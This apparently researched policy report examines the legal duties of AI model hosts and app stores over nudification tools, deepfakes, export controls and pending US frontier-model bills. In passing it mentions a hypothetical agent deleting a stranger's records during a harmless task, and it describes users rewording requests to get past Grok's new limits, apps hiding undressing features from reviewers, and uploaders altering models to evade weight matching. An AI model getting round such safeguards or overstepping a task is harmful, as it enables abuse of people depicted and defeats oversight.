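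The earliest evidence on compliance concerns commercial undressing websites. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that researchers at the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation checked the ten most popular sites on the afternoon of December 2 and found nine still online. The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. The one that appeared to have closed was governed by Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

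A check on the first day cannot show how well the ban will work, because regulators need time to investigate and some sites may add safeguards. Several national authorities are also new, including Ireland's AI Office, which was then only five months old and will oversee many large technology companies. No comparable count exists yet for Hugging Face's Spaces, but AI Forensics could produce one by repeating its summer test.

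### The Online Safety Act and Civitai's withdrawal

Britain's Online Safety Act covers "user-to-user" services, where one user can come across material that another has posted. Its definition of content includes "data of any description", which is broad enough to cover a model file. Hugging Face therefore seems to be covered if it has a significant number of British users. Managed catalogues mostly are not covered, because customers normally cannot see each other's models, but an app that a customer builds on a catalogue may be. Ofcom, the regulator, said in an open letter in November 2024 that the Act can apply to sites where users share chatbots they have made.

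Since March 2025, these services have had to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. The most serious categories include CSAM and intimate image abuse. Since July 2025, sites that allow pornography have also had to use effective age checks. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can ask a court to block a site.

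The Act is easier to apply to the pictures on a model's page than to the model itself. Its definition of illegal content refers to words, images, speech and sounds, and model weights are none of these. A repository that removed the sample images but kept the model file could argue that it had complied. Ofcom might reply that the site has a separate duty to reduce the risk of people using it to commit offences.

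In July 2025, shortly before the age-check rules took effect, Civitai blocked visitors from Britain, citing the cost and legal risk of complying with the Act. The block made the site's models harder to find in Britain, though people could still reach the site with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. It did not protect a British woman whose likeness had been uploaded by someone in another country. It also shut out British users who made landscapes or cartoon characters and had broken no rule.

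The Act's treatment of chatbots leaves another gap. Paul Weiss lists Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, among the authorities that opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualized images. Ofcom could investigate X, where users shared the images, but said in February 2026 that it could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images, because of how the Act applies to chatbots. A managed catalogue that generates an image for one customer and shows it to nobody else could fall into the same gap. Also in February, the government said it would extend the illegal content duties to all chatbots.

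### British offences aimed at AI tools

The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in February 2025, would also make it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI tool made or adapted to create CSAM. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let approved AI developers and child-protection organizations legally test whether models can create CSAM.

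The offence would apply to files, so the AI Act's distinction between a model and a system would not matter. Someone who fine-tuned an image model on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and uploaded the model would be supplying a prohibited tool, even if nobody ran it. A repository that knowingly kept the file could also be liable. An ordinary image model that can be misused to make CSAM would probably not be covered, because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose.

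In December 2025 the government promised a similar ban on creating or supplying nudification tools, and in January 2026 it said it would add this to the same bill. Its plan targeted tools designed to undress people. The EU's ban also covers general image editors that undress people because their providers failed to add reasonable safeguards.

The bill was still before Parliament in February 2026, and parts of an act can start at different times, so a host with British users needs to check whether these offences have become law and when each takes effect. Under a related law, it has been illegal in England and Wales since February 2026 to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. That law applies to the person who wants the image, whichever host's model they use.

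## What does US law require of hosts, and what would the pending bills add?

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's Digital Services Act, and no general federal law requires hosts to test the models they list or watch for misuse. But hosts must report child sexual abuse material they know about, and since May 2026 many sites have had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Since November, companies that run data centres abroad have needed to know how much computing power they supply to Chinese-owned customers. Most other obligations come from contracts, and a 1996 law protects hosts from many lawsuits over what their users upload.

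### Section 230 and uploaded models

Section 230 of the Communications Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It overrides conflicting state laws but does not block federal criminal cases or intellectual property claims. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act sets out a separate notice-and-takedown process for copyright, which is why copyright owners have a more formal way to complain on Hugging Face than others do.

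American hosts can keep this protection even after being told about the material. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), a federal appeals court ruled for AOL although the victim had repeatedly complained about an anonymous user's false adverts that gave his phone number. If a woman told a US repository that a file called "Test model" reproduces her face in sexual images, the repository could ignore her and still have a strong defence against a suit for damages. In the EU, a precise report can end the host's safe harbour.

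Section 230 also protects a host that removes objectionable material in good faith. Hugging Face could therefore test its Spaces and take down the undressing tools with less legal risk than in Europe, where each confirmed result might count as knowledge of illegal content. It also faces little legal risk under Section 230 if it never tests its Spaces.

### Does Section 230 cover output from the host's own servers?

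Section 230 protects hosts only for information from "another information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A file of model weights is easily covered, because the uploader supplied it. A picture generated by a Hugging Face Space is harder to classify, because the visitor supplied the photograph and the instruction, the Space's creator wrote the code, a developer trained the model, and Hugging Face's computer ran it.

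The host can argue that it only ran a neutral tool. In 2008, a federal appeals court held that Roommates.com lost its protection where it made users answer questions about things like their sex and sexual orientation, because it had helped create the allegedly discriminatory content. The site kept its protection for a comments box where users could write what they liked. Running whatever code and prompts other people supply resembles offering that comments box.

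A victim could answer, as under the DSA, that the picture did not exist until the host's machine made it. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry goes beyond selecting or analysing other people's content, and so falls outside Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it does not cover generative AI. Neither statement binds a court. In 2023, two senators proposed a bill to explicitly exclude generative AI, but it did not become law.

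A host probably has a better claim than a developer, because the developer's training largely determines how the model responds. The host's claim weakens the more it shapes the result, for instance by adding its own instructions to each prompt or marketing a tool for a harmful use.

Victims can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over the service's design. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), an appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because the claim concerned Snap's own product, not a user's post. A victim might similarly argue that a host designed an image service badly by offering no way to check the output.

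One lawsuit tested part of this theory against a company that supplied technology and computing power. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims against Google go ahead, including one that treated it as the maker of a component in a defective product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

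Google's alleged role went well beyond hosting. Garcia claimed that Google had helped develop the underlying technology, and former Google engineers had founded Character Technologies. The ruling is therefore weak support for a suit against AWS for running a model that it did not train or build into the customer's product.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a computer-made image that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. Since May 19, 2026, covered platforms have also had to run a removal procedure. They must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, and the Act gives victims no right to sue the platform.

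A platform is covered if it serves the public and mainly provides a forum for material that users make. Civitai fits this definition well because it hosts galleries of users' pictures, and Hugging Face probably fits it too. Amazon Bedrock is not a public forum, although a customer could use it to build an image-sharing app that is one.

The victim's request must contain enough information for the platform to find the image. This requirement suits the sample pictures on a model's page better than the model itself, as with the European and British rules. The Act borrows a definition of "visual depiction" that includes stored data a computer can convert into an image, so a victim could argue that a LoRA trained on her photographs qualifies. But the definition fits an ordinary image file much better, because a LoRA can produce any number of different pictures. An undressing Space fits the definition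 even less, because it contains no picture of her.

A repository might therefore comply by deleting the sample pictures and keeping the model. A visitor who then used the model to generate new pictures would not commit the Act's publishing offence if they kept them private. In June 2026, Transformer reported that the United States had not explicitly banned distributing such tools. Britain had passed a ban but had not yet put it into effect.

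### State laws against deepfake suppliers

California comes closer to regulating suppliers. Under AB 621, which took effect in January 2026, victims can sue people who knowingly facilitate or recklessly assist the creation and disclosure of sexual deepfakes. A court can also presume that a company broke the law if it helps keep a "deepfake pornography service" running for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the service is doing. Victims can seek up to $250,000 in malicious cases, and public prosecutors can seek civil penalties.

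The service's primary purpose must be to make sexual deepfakes. That would cover a website that exists to undress women in photos, but not a general image editor that some customers misuse, or Hugging Face as a whole. A single Space might qualify, and a prosecutor could then argue that Hugging Face enables it by supplying the computer it runs on.

Hugging Face would probably reply that Section 230 overrides AB 621. The prosecutor could answer that the case is about supplying computing power, not publishing anyone's words or pictures. Doe v. GTE (2003) may pose some difficulty for the prosecutor. In that case, college athletes sued the company that hosted websites selling videos secretly filmed in locker rooms. A federal appeals court ruled for the host, reasoning partly that a company does not normally become an accomplice by selling an ordinary service to a wrongdoer. AB 621 differs because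 it applies after a specific warning.

Prosecutors have so far mainly pursued the people who run the undressing services. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such websites. No widely reported US judgment has held a model repository or managed catalogue liable for another company's model.

### Senator Hassan's letter to Hugging Face

On July 30, 2026, two days after AI Forensics published its audit of Spaces, Senator Maggie Hassan sent Hugging Face five groups of questions, with a deadline of August 20. The letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee, asks for information that outside researchers cannot get from the site's public pages:

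- how Hugging Face reviewed an image-editing Space before it became public, and what it did about prompts that broke its rules
- what it had changed since the report, how many Spaces it had found that could make non-consensual intimate images, and how many it had removed
- whether it had ever tried to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform, and what exactly prevented it
- which safeguards were the job of Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer or another supplier
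- how a person could report that someone had used a hosted tool to make intimate images of her

The question about filters is useful because the company reportedly said that filtering the whole platform was not technically possible. An engineer could do little to evaluate that claim without a description of a failed attempt. The number of removals would also fill a gap in the outside studies.

Hassan also cited a 2025 article on audio deepfakes, in which Bao Kham Chau and George He argue that companies controlling the infrastructure for generative AI are well placed to reduce misuse and should take reasonable steps once they learn of it. That standard is stricter than Section 230's. Hassan's letter was a request for information, not an order, and Hugging Face does not appear to have published a reply.

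### What customers agree to

Contracts fill part of the gap. A business that uses an outside developer's model on Bedrock must follow both AWS's rules and the developer's. ConductAtlas' *Bedrock third-party model terms apply* records the clause in AWS's service terms dated October 1, 2026, under which AWS offers these models as "Third-Party Content" and customers accept the applicable terms by using them.

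A company whose app uses both Claude and Meta's Llama therefore has three sets of rules to follow. According to ConductAtlas' *Layered Model Provider Acceptable Use Policy*, model developers can update their policies separately from AWS's agreement. A use that was acceptable when the company built its app could later become a breach, even if the model and AWS's terms haven't changed.

In 2025, AWS's standard customer agreement made customers responsible for what their end users did and required them to cover AWS's losses if a third party sued over use that broke the agreement or the law. If a dating app let its users generate fake nudes of each other, AWS could suspend the app and pass on some of its legal costs to the app's owner. AWS had no such claim against the individual users, because they had signed no agreement with it.

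These terms allow a host to act but don't require it to. AWS "may" suspend a customer for a breach, so it can choose to give a large customer another warning instead. The woman in the fake picture usually can't enforce the contract because she isn't a party to it. A developer is better placed to enforce its own rules, since the customer has accepted those too, but on Bedrock the developer can't see the traffic that would reveal a breach.

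### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers run customer identification programmes, as banks must. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* explains that the proposal also covered foreign resellers, who might otherwise have sold American computing power to customers unknown to the provider. Under the proposal, the department could also have restricted foreign attackers' access.

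Providers would have had to collect details such as each customer's name, address, payment source and internet addresses. The aim was to identify foreign users, but this would have required checking every customer. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposal would have applied unevenly to model hosts. It covered services, including free ones, on which customers can run software they choose. The reserved machines in Microsoft Foundry would probably have qualified, and Spaces, where creators run their own code, might have too. A company that only sent prompts to a ready-made model on Bedrock might have fallen outside the proposal.

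The Commerce Department had not finished the rule when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the order behind its AI-training provisions. He left in place the order behind its identification requirement, which dates from his first term, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. Hosts still have a reason to check names, because US law forbids most dealings with people and companies on sanctions lists.

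### The November 2026 rule on Chinese customers

The government then tried to address the problem by regulating access to chips. Export controls had limited the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* notes that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill meant to close this gap.

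The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a regulation on November 19, 2026. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the purpose as aligning the rules for remote access with those for shipping chips. Anyone exporting advanced AI chips, or transferring them abroad, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

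Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

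- TPP of one H100: 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- Chips needed to reach the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A Chinese start-up that sends a few thousand prompts a day to a managed catalogue falls far below this threshold. But the threshold applies across "linked" data centres that share work, and a large cloud company may have many of them. Morrison Foerster advises such companies to consider separating the machines that serve these customers, and suggests asking BIS how it will add up the computing power. Comments are open until January 19, 2027.

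To use the rule's threshold, a host must find out where each large customer has its headquarters and who ultimately owns it. A billing address isn't enough, because a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese retailer counts as Chinese, as BIS had already stressed for direct chip sales in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The host must also measure how much computing power the customer uses and ask whether the customer is buying for someone else. Deliberate ignorance is no defence, because US export law counts wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

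Whoever exports or transfers the chips must get the licence, so a chip seller will ask the data centre about its customers, and the data centre will ask the same of the host that rents its machines. A router owns no chips, but a host may want to know whose requests the router is forwarding. A data centre that changes an existing machine's use can also need a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to the listed companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

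Data centres inside the United States seem to be largely outside this part of the rule, since their chips have not gone abroad. Wiley says the rule narrows BIS's older position on cloud computing but does not abandon it. That position fits poorly with the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5, in which the government treated foreign nationals' use of a model as something export law could stop.

BIS also removed an export category for model weights. It had created the category in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces the rule's warning to cloud companies that they risked aiding an export violation if they helped certain foreign customers train a model in the category. That warning no longer applies because the category is gone.

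Checking customers for this purpose could also give hosts information relevant to misuse, such as that a customer has hidden its owner. But the rule does not depend on what customers do with a model. An American fraudster who rents one chip would easily pass the check, while a supplier needs a licence to serve a Chinese hospital group that rents 800 H100s abroad for medical research.

### Three federal bills for frontier models

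By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most capable models, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Status on December 4, 2026 | Who would test models | Power to stop a model |
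|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Put forward by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | The government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Announced by Senator Adam Schiff on December 3 | Independent organizations | A developer would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release and issue emergency orders |

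Trahan first introduced the FRONTIER Act in July as a bipartisan bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the July version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision, which, like the other two proposals, would leave stronger state laws in place.

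The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties among the bill's measures. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but point out that most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

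The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. The sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills and could change the definitions.

### Would a host count as a developer?

A host that only runs someone else's model would probably not count as a developer under these proposals. Their sponsors describe duties for frontier developers and labs, and the proposals build on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which define a developer as someone who trains a model. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act kept this approach. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft added a minimum revenue of $50 million, and PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) says it left most deployers outside its direct scope. In July, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to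 set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described duties that varied with the developer's size.

A small change of wording could extend the bills to hosts. If "deployment" means making a model available to customers, AWS arguably deploys Claude when it offers the model on Bedrock. But if it means the developer's decision to release the model, AWS is only carrying out that decision. The definition matters most for the MONITOR Act, because a host might have to confirm that a model has approval before listing it. Congress would also have to decide whether approval still applies after someone fine-tunes the model or removes its refusals.

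### What a blocking order would mean for a catalogue

For a closed model, an order to the developer could work much as the June order did, when AWS cut off access on Bedrock at Anthropic's request. A law that let the government order AWS directly would make clear that AWS had to comply. It would also need to set a deadline and the amount of notice customers should get.

Open weights are harder to restrict. A regulator could stop an American developer from releasing them, but after release it would need power over each host that offered a copy, and even that power would not cover copies people had already saved.

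Legal power over hosts matters more when models come from abroad. A US agency cannot easily put evaluators inside DeepSeek's offices in China, but it could tell Microsoft to stop offering DeepSeek R1. If the law bound only developers, a foreign company that ignored it might still reach American customers through an American host.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. If a customer's agent on Bedrock deleted a stranger's records while trying to finish a harmless task, the developer might have to pay, even though AWS ran the model and held any record of what it did. That risk would give developers good reason to demand incident reports from AWS in their contracts, or to insist on operating their models themselves, as Anthropic does in Foundry.

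## How do hosts' duties compare with those of app stores and content platforms?

Apple and Google examine each app before customers can download it. YouTube, Facebook and package registries (sites where programmers share reusable code) mostly let people post first and look for violations afterwards. A managed catalogue such as Amazon Bedrock most resembles an app store, because the company chooses what to list, while Hugging Face is closer to a package registry. Several of the older services' methods work less well on AI models. Reviewers can compare an app with its declared purpose, but a general-purpose model has none, and file matching misses slightly altered copies of a banned model.

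### How an app store controls its apps

A developer must open an account and prove their identity before offering an app. Apple charges $99 a year and Google a single fee of $25. These checks make it harder for a banned developer to come back under another name, though they can still borrow or buy someone else's account.

The developer then submits the app with a description and answers questions about its content to determine its age rating. Software and employees check the app and each new version against the store's rules. Apple counted more than 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejected over 1.9 million, about a quarter. Developers can fix a rejected app and resubmit it.

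Removing an app from the store stops new downloads but usually leaves installed copies working. If an app is dangerous, Google can also disable or delete it on people's phones, because Google supplies the software that runs the phones. Hugging Face has no such control over the computers where people keep downloaded models.

A store can also demand changes to how a developer runs its service. In January 2021 Apple removed Parler, a social network, because of posts encouraging violence around the attack on the US Capitol. Apple (2021) defended the decision in a letter to two members of Congress and described app review as part of how it curates the store. Apple let the app return that spring after Parler improved its moderation.

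### Undressing apps that passed review

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, searched Google Play and Apple's App Store for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of apps, including some from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. The group's *Broken Promises* identifies 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store that could show a clothed woman naked or in very little clothing. Thirty-eight were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps.

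The testers tried only the apps' free features, using AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. They counted some apps based only on the templates displayed, without making an image. Together, the apps had 705 million downloads, but that figure includes people who wanted an ordinary photo editor or video maker.

Both stores already had rules against such apps, and Google's specifically ban apps that claim to undress people. AI Dress Up, an app on Google Play rated for all ages, blurred the naked picture and warned of adult content, then offered a "tap to view" button.

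Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps and warned other developers to fix theirs. Google removed 31. Each company took down somewhat more than half of the apps on its list within days of receiving it. The outside testing also led AI Dress Up's developer to release a version with stronger filters.

The group repeated the exercise in April, testing the top ten results for each of seven search terms. According to Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, 18 of 46 apps in Apple's results and 20 of 49 in Google's could undress women or show them scantily clad. The terms included "deepnude", so these rates of about 40% do not describe the stores as a whole. Both stores also sold advertisements for such apps and suggested search terms that led to more of them. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

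In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) selected apps by function, not by signs of sexual use. They searched for "face swap", found 420 apps, and tested the 155 that worked and let users combine any two pictures. In each app, they tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using four pairs of pictures that varied in sex and skin tone.

| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
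|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four swaps | 68 | 41 | 109 |
| Refused some | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Refused all four | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Apps tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

None of the 155 store descriptions mentioned making nude images. Neither an app's popularity nor its terms of service predicted whether it had a filter. A reviewer could not have identified the unsafe apps by reading their descriptions and terms, but could have caught most of them by testing each app with a single nude picture.

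In Apple's store, 80% of the apps allowed every swap, compared with 59% in Google's. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that policy may explain part of the gap, because Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple had no specific rule. Most of the Google apps still allowed every swap despite that requirement.

Reface, one of the most popular apps in the study, blocked three of the four pairs but allowed the one showing a man with darker skin. Its lawyer had told Tech Transparency Project that Google investigated the app after the January report and found it fully compliant with the store's policies. This suggests that an app can pass a store's review even if its filter fails to protect some people.

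### Apps that change after approval

Some developers also hide an app's real function from reviewers. AI Forensics traced a network of apps that looked like tools for hairstyles or pet portraits. People who installed one from the store saw those features, but people who arrived through certain advertisements on Meta's services could see an interface for making sexual images.

The network had 444 app records, according to 林's (2026) Taiwanese news report, *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*. On September 11, 2026, only 27 of these apps were still on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store. Apple said the apps followed the rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers later replaced the web pages the apps loaded. Apple removed 19 apps after journalists supplied the web addresses, as AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) also reports. Google had already removed most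 of those in its store.

Apple changed its guidelines on October 16 to ban apps that conceal a harmful function during review. Sherman (2026) points out in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that the old rules already prohibited these apps. Sherman campaigns against the stores' conduct for UltraViolet Action, a feminist advocacy group, but the point seems right because Apple's difficulty was detecting the apps, which a clearer rule does not solve.

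These investigations show that app review misses many undressing apps, including some that an ordinary search would find. They cannot measure how well review works overall, because nobody outside the companies knows how many such apps reviewers rejected.

### The pressure over Grok

After users of Grok began sexualizing pictures of real people in large numbers, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google on January 9, 2026, to remove Grok and X, the social network where people shared the images, from their app stores (Reuters, *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off*, 2026).

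Apple and Google had argued, including in court, that an app store is safer than letting people download apps directly. In *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, the senators warned that inaction would undermine those claims. They also contrasted the delay with how quickly the companies, under government pressure, had removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement.

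Neither store removed X or Grok, but Apple was acting in private. In a letter to the senators dated January 30, which NBC News later obtained, Apple wrote that it had found both apps in breach of its guidelines and had demanded a plan for moderating content. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple rejected xAI's first update as inadequate, then accepted X's next version but rejected Grok's again and warned that it could remove the app. Apple approved a later version of Grok after further changes.

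Apple therefore got a large developer to add safeguards without shutting down a service that many people used for other things. But the public could not see the standard Apple had applied, and NBC found that users could still get around some of the new limits by rewording requests. Grok would have stayed available on the web even if the stores had removed it.

The pressure continued after Grok changed. In May, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition of 55 organizations asking state attorneys general to take legal action against both stores. In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters over eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Chiu had previously sued the operators of undressing websites, and with these letters he turned to the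 companies that distribute such tools.

### Laws that give app stores duties

The main US laws aimed at app stores concern users' ages. Utah passed the first in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. The Texas act required stores to verify every account holder's age, link each child's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent before each download or purchase. It also required developers to give their apps age ratings.

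On December 23, 2025, about a week before the Texas act was due to take effect, federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it, finding that it probably violates the First Amendment. He compared the law to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door. The order was preliminary and Texas appealed, so it did not settle whether such laws are constitutional. In October 2025, California adopted a milder law, due to take effect in January 2027. It relies on the age someone enters when setting up a device and does not require proof.

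An age rating suits a game better than an AI model, because the same language model can help a ten-year-old with fractions or write pornography, depending on the request and the filters around it. A rating would have to apply to the finished service, such as a chatbot, and the host of the underlying model may not know who uses the service.

China's labelling rules, which took effect on September 1, 2025, require app stores to ask during review whether an app generates content with AI. If it does, the store must check the developer's materials on labelling. The rules call for labels that people can see or hear and for hidden ones in a file's metadata, the information stored alongside its content.

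A managed catalogue could ask its customers the same question, but it would often have to trust the answer, because the customer's app usually adds the visible label after the model has produced the picture. A repository is in an even weaker position, because someone who downloads an image model can run it with software that adds no label. A developer willing to disguise an undressing app as a pet-portrait tool would presumably also lie about labels.

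US law does little to require app stores to look for undressing tools. Daffalla and colleagues argue that the Take It Down Act's removal duty probably does not reach app stores, because the stores distribute the apps but do not host the images. Model files on a repository raise much the same problem. Minnesota passed the first state ban on nudification apps in April 2026, and Daffalla and colleagues expect it to test how far the First Amendment allows such laws to go.

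### App review applied to a model

A reviewer can test a face-swap app by checking that it makes the joke pictures it advertises, then seeing what it does with a nude photograph. The developer of a general language model may advertise it for writing, coding and analysis. Ransomware is code, so the advertised uses do not exclude it, and the reviewer needs a list of unacceptable results. Such a list is fairly simple to write for naked pictures of a real person, but harder for hacking, where the same answer can help a criminal or a company testing its own network.

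The number of models is a smaller obstacle to testing than it may seem, since Apple handled more than twice as many app submissions in 2024 as Hugging Face has models. If a basic test took ten minutes of staff time, testing 3 million models would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working for a year. Most of those models have few users, so a repository could begin with the popular ones. However, Apple takes a commission of up to 30% on sales within apps, while most models on Hugging Face are free and earn it no commission.

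Some hosts can control updates more easily than Apple can. AWS runs Claude in accounts that Anthropic cannot access, so a developer there could not quietly replace an approved model the way the hidden network replaced its web pages. In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic operates Claude and could change the safeguards around it without going through Microsoft. A Hugging Face Space that sends its work to an outside service has the same weakness as those apps, because its creator can change the service after a test without changing the code on the site.

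A host that runs a model can also see misuse that an app store cannot. Of the face-swap apps whose privacy policies said where they processed pictures of faces, 81 used remote servers and 17 used the phone itself. Whoever runs those servers could check the pictures. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator, a publication about online deception, that the underlying models were not built to prevent this use, and that neither app developers nor the stores took the necessary precautions.

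An app built on another company's model can lack the safeguards in that company's own app, as one case in the April tests shows. Grok's own app refused to undress women in the group's pictures, but an app called "Uncensored AI", which sent its requests to xAI, produced a topless image. Its Tokyo-based developer said he "had no idea" Grok could do this and tightened the moderation settings. An app store that tested only Grok's own app would have missed the problem, while xAI could have checked the requests from both apps.

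### Matching against known files

Content platforms find much illegal material by comparing uploads with lists of known files. An ordinary hash changes completely if anyone alters the file, so for photographs the platforms use perceptual hashes, which describe how a picture looks. A simple version works like this:

1. A program shrinks the picture to a small grey grid.
2. It compares neighbouring squares and writes 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if it is not.
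3. It compares the resulting string, perhaps 64 digits long, with the strings on the list.
4. If only a few digits differ, it reports a match.

Resizing a photograph or saving it at lower quality changes few of the digits in its perceptual hash, so the copy still matches. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, developed in 2009 to find child sexual abuse material, uses a more sophisticated method to match copies. StopNCII lets adults create a hash of an intimate picture on their own device and share only the hash with participating platforms.

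Matching images against lists of known ones works for photographs on a model's page and those that customers submit to a hosted model, but not for newly generated pictures, because they aren't on any list.

Model files are harder to match. Converting a model from pickle to safetensors gives the file a different hash even if every weight stays the same. A repository could compare the weights directly, by dividing the size of the difference between two models by the size of the original:

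‖w′ − w‖ ÷ ‖w‖

Here w is the list of the original model's weights, w′ is the other model's list, and the bars mean the length of a list treated as an arrow in space. An exact copy scores 0, and a lightly fine-tuned copy scores slightly more. Two unrelated models of the same design and similar size would score about 1.4, the square root of 2, because their weights are almost uncorrelated.

A low score shows that two models are related, but a repository cannot use the score alone to decide which models to remove, because an abliterated model and a harmless customer-service model can both be close to the same original. An uploader can also rearrange a model's internal units so that the weights look different but the answers stay the same. Someone who trains a new LoRA of the same actress from the same photographs will also get different weights. A list of banned models is therefore useful mainly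 against people who re-upload files without changing them, as many of Civitai's archivists did.

### Trusted reporters, appeals and published figures

Platforms give priority to reports from expert organizations, as the Digital Services Act requires in the EU. One such organization is the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online. An expert can judge a photograph by looking at it, but to judge a model, they may have to run it and record what it produces. AI Forensics did this with public Spaces, but it would not know that a private application on Bedrock existed.

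Both sides in an appeal over a video can argue about the same few minutes of footage, but when the appeal is over a model, the uploader may correctly point to thousands of harmless uses and the complainant to one harmful use. The platform needs a rule about which matters more before such an appeal can resolve much.

Transparency reports usually give the number of items a company removed. A high number can mean good enforcement or a lot of bad material, so YouTube also estimates how much it missed. Its staff review a random sample of viewed videos and calculate the share of views that went to videos that broke its rules. For the last quarter of 2020, the estimate was 16 to 18 views in every 10,000.

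A repository could sample downloads in the same way. Suppose 0.2% of downloads were of models that broke its rules. A sample of 10,000 downloads would contain about 20 such cases, and chance alone would usually keep the count between about 11 and 29. A sample of that size would be enough to detect a doubling of the rate. But the rate would not show what people did with the models, whereas a video view is itself the exposure that YouTube wants to prevent.

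### What package registries do

Programmers download ready-made code, called packages, from registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone can publish a package without prior review, and the registry's staff and outside security companies look for malware afterwards. Hugging Face works in much the same way.

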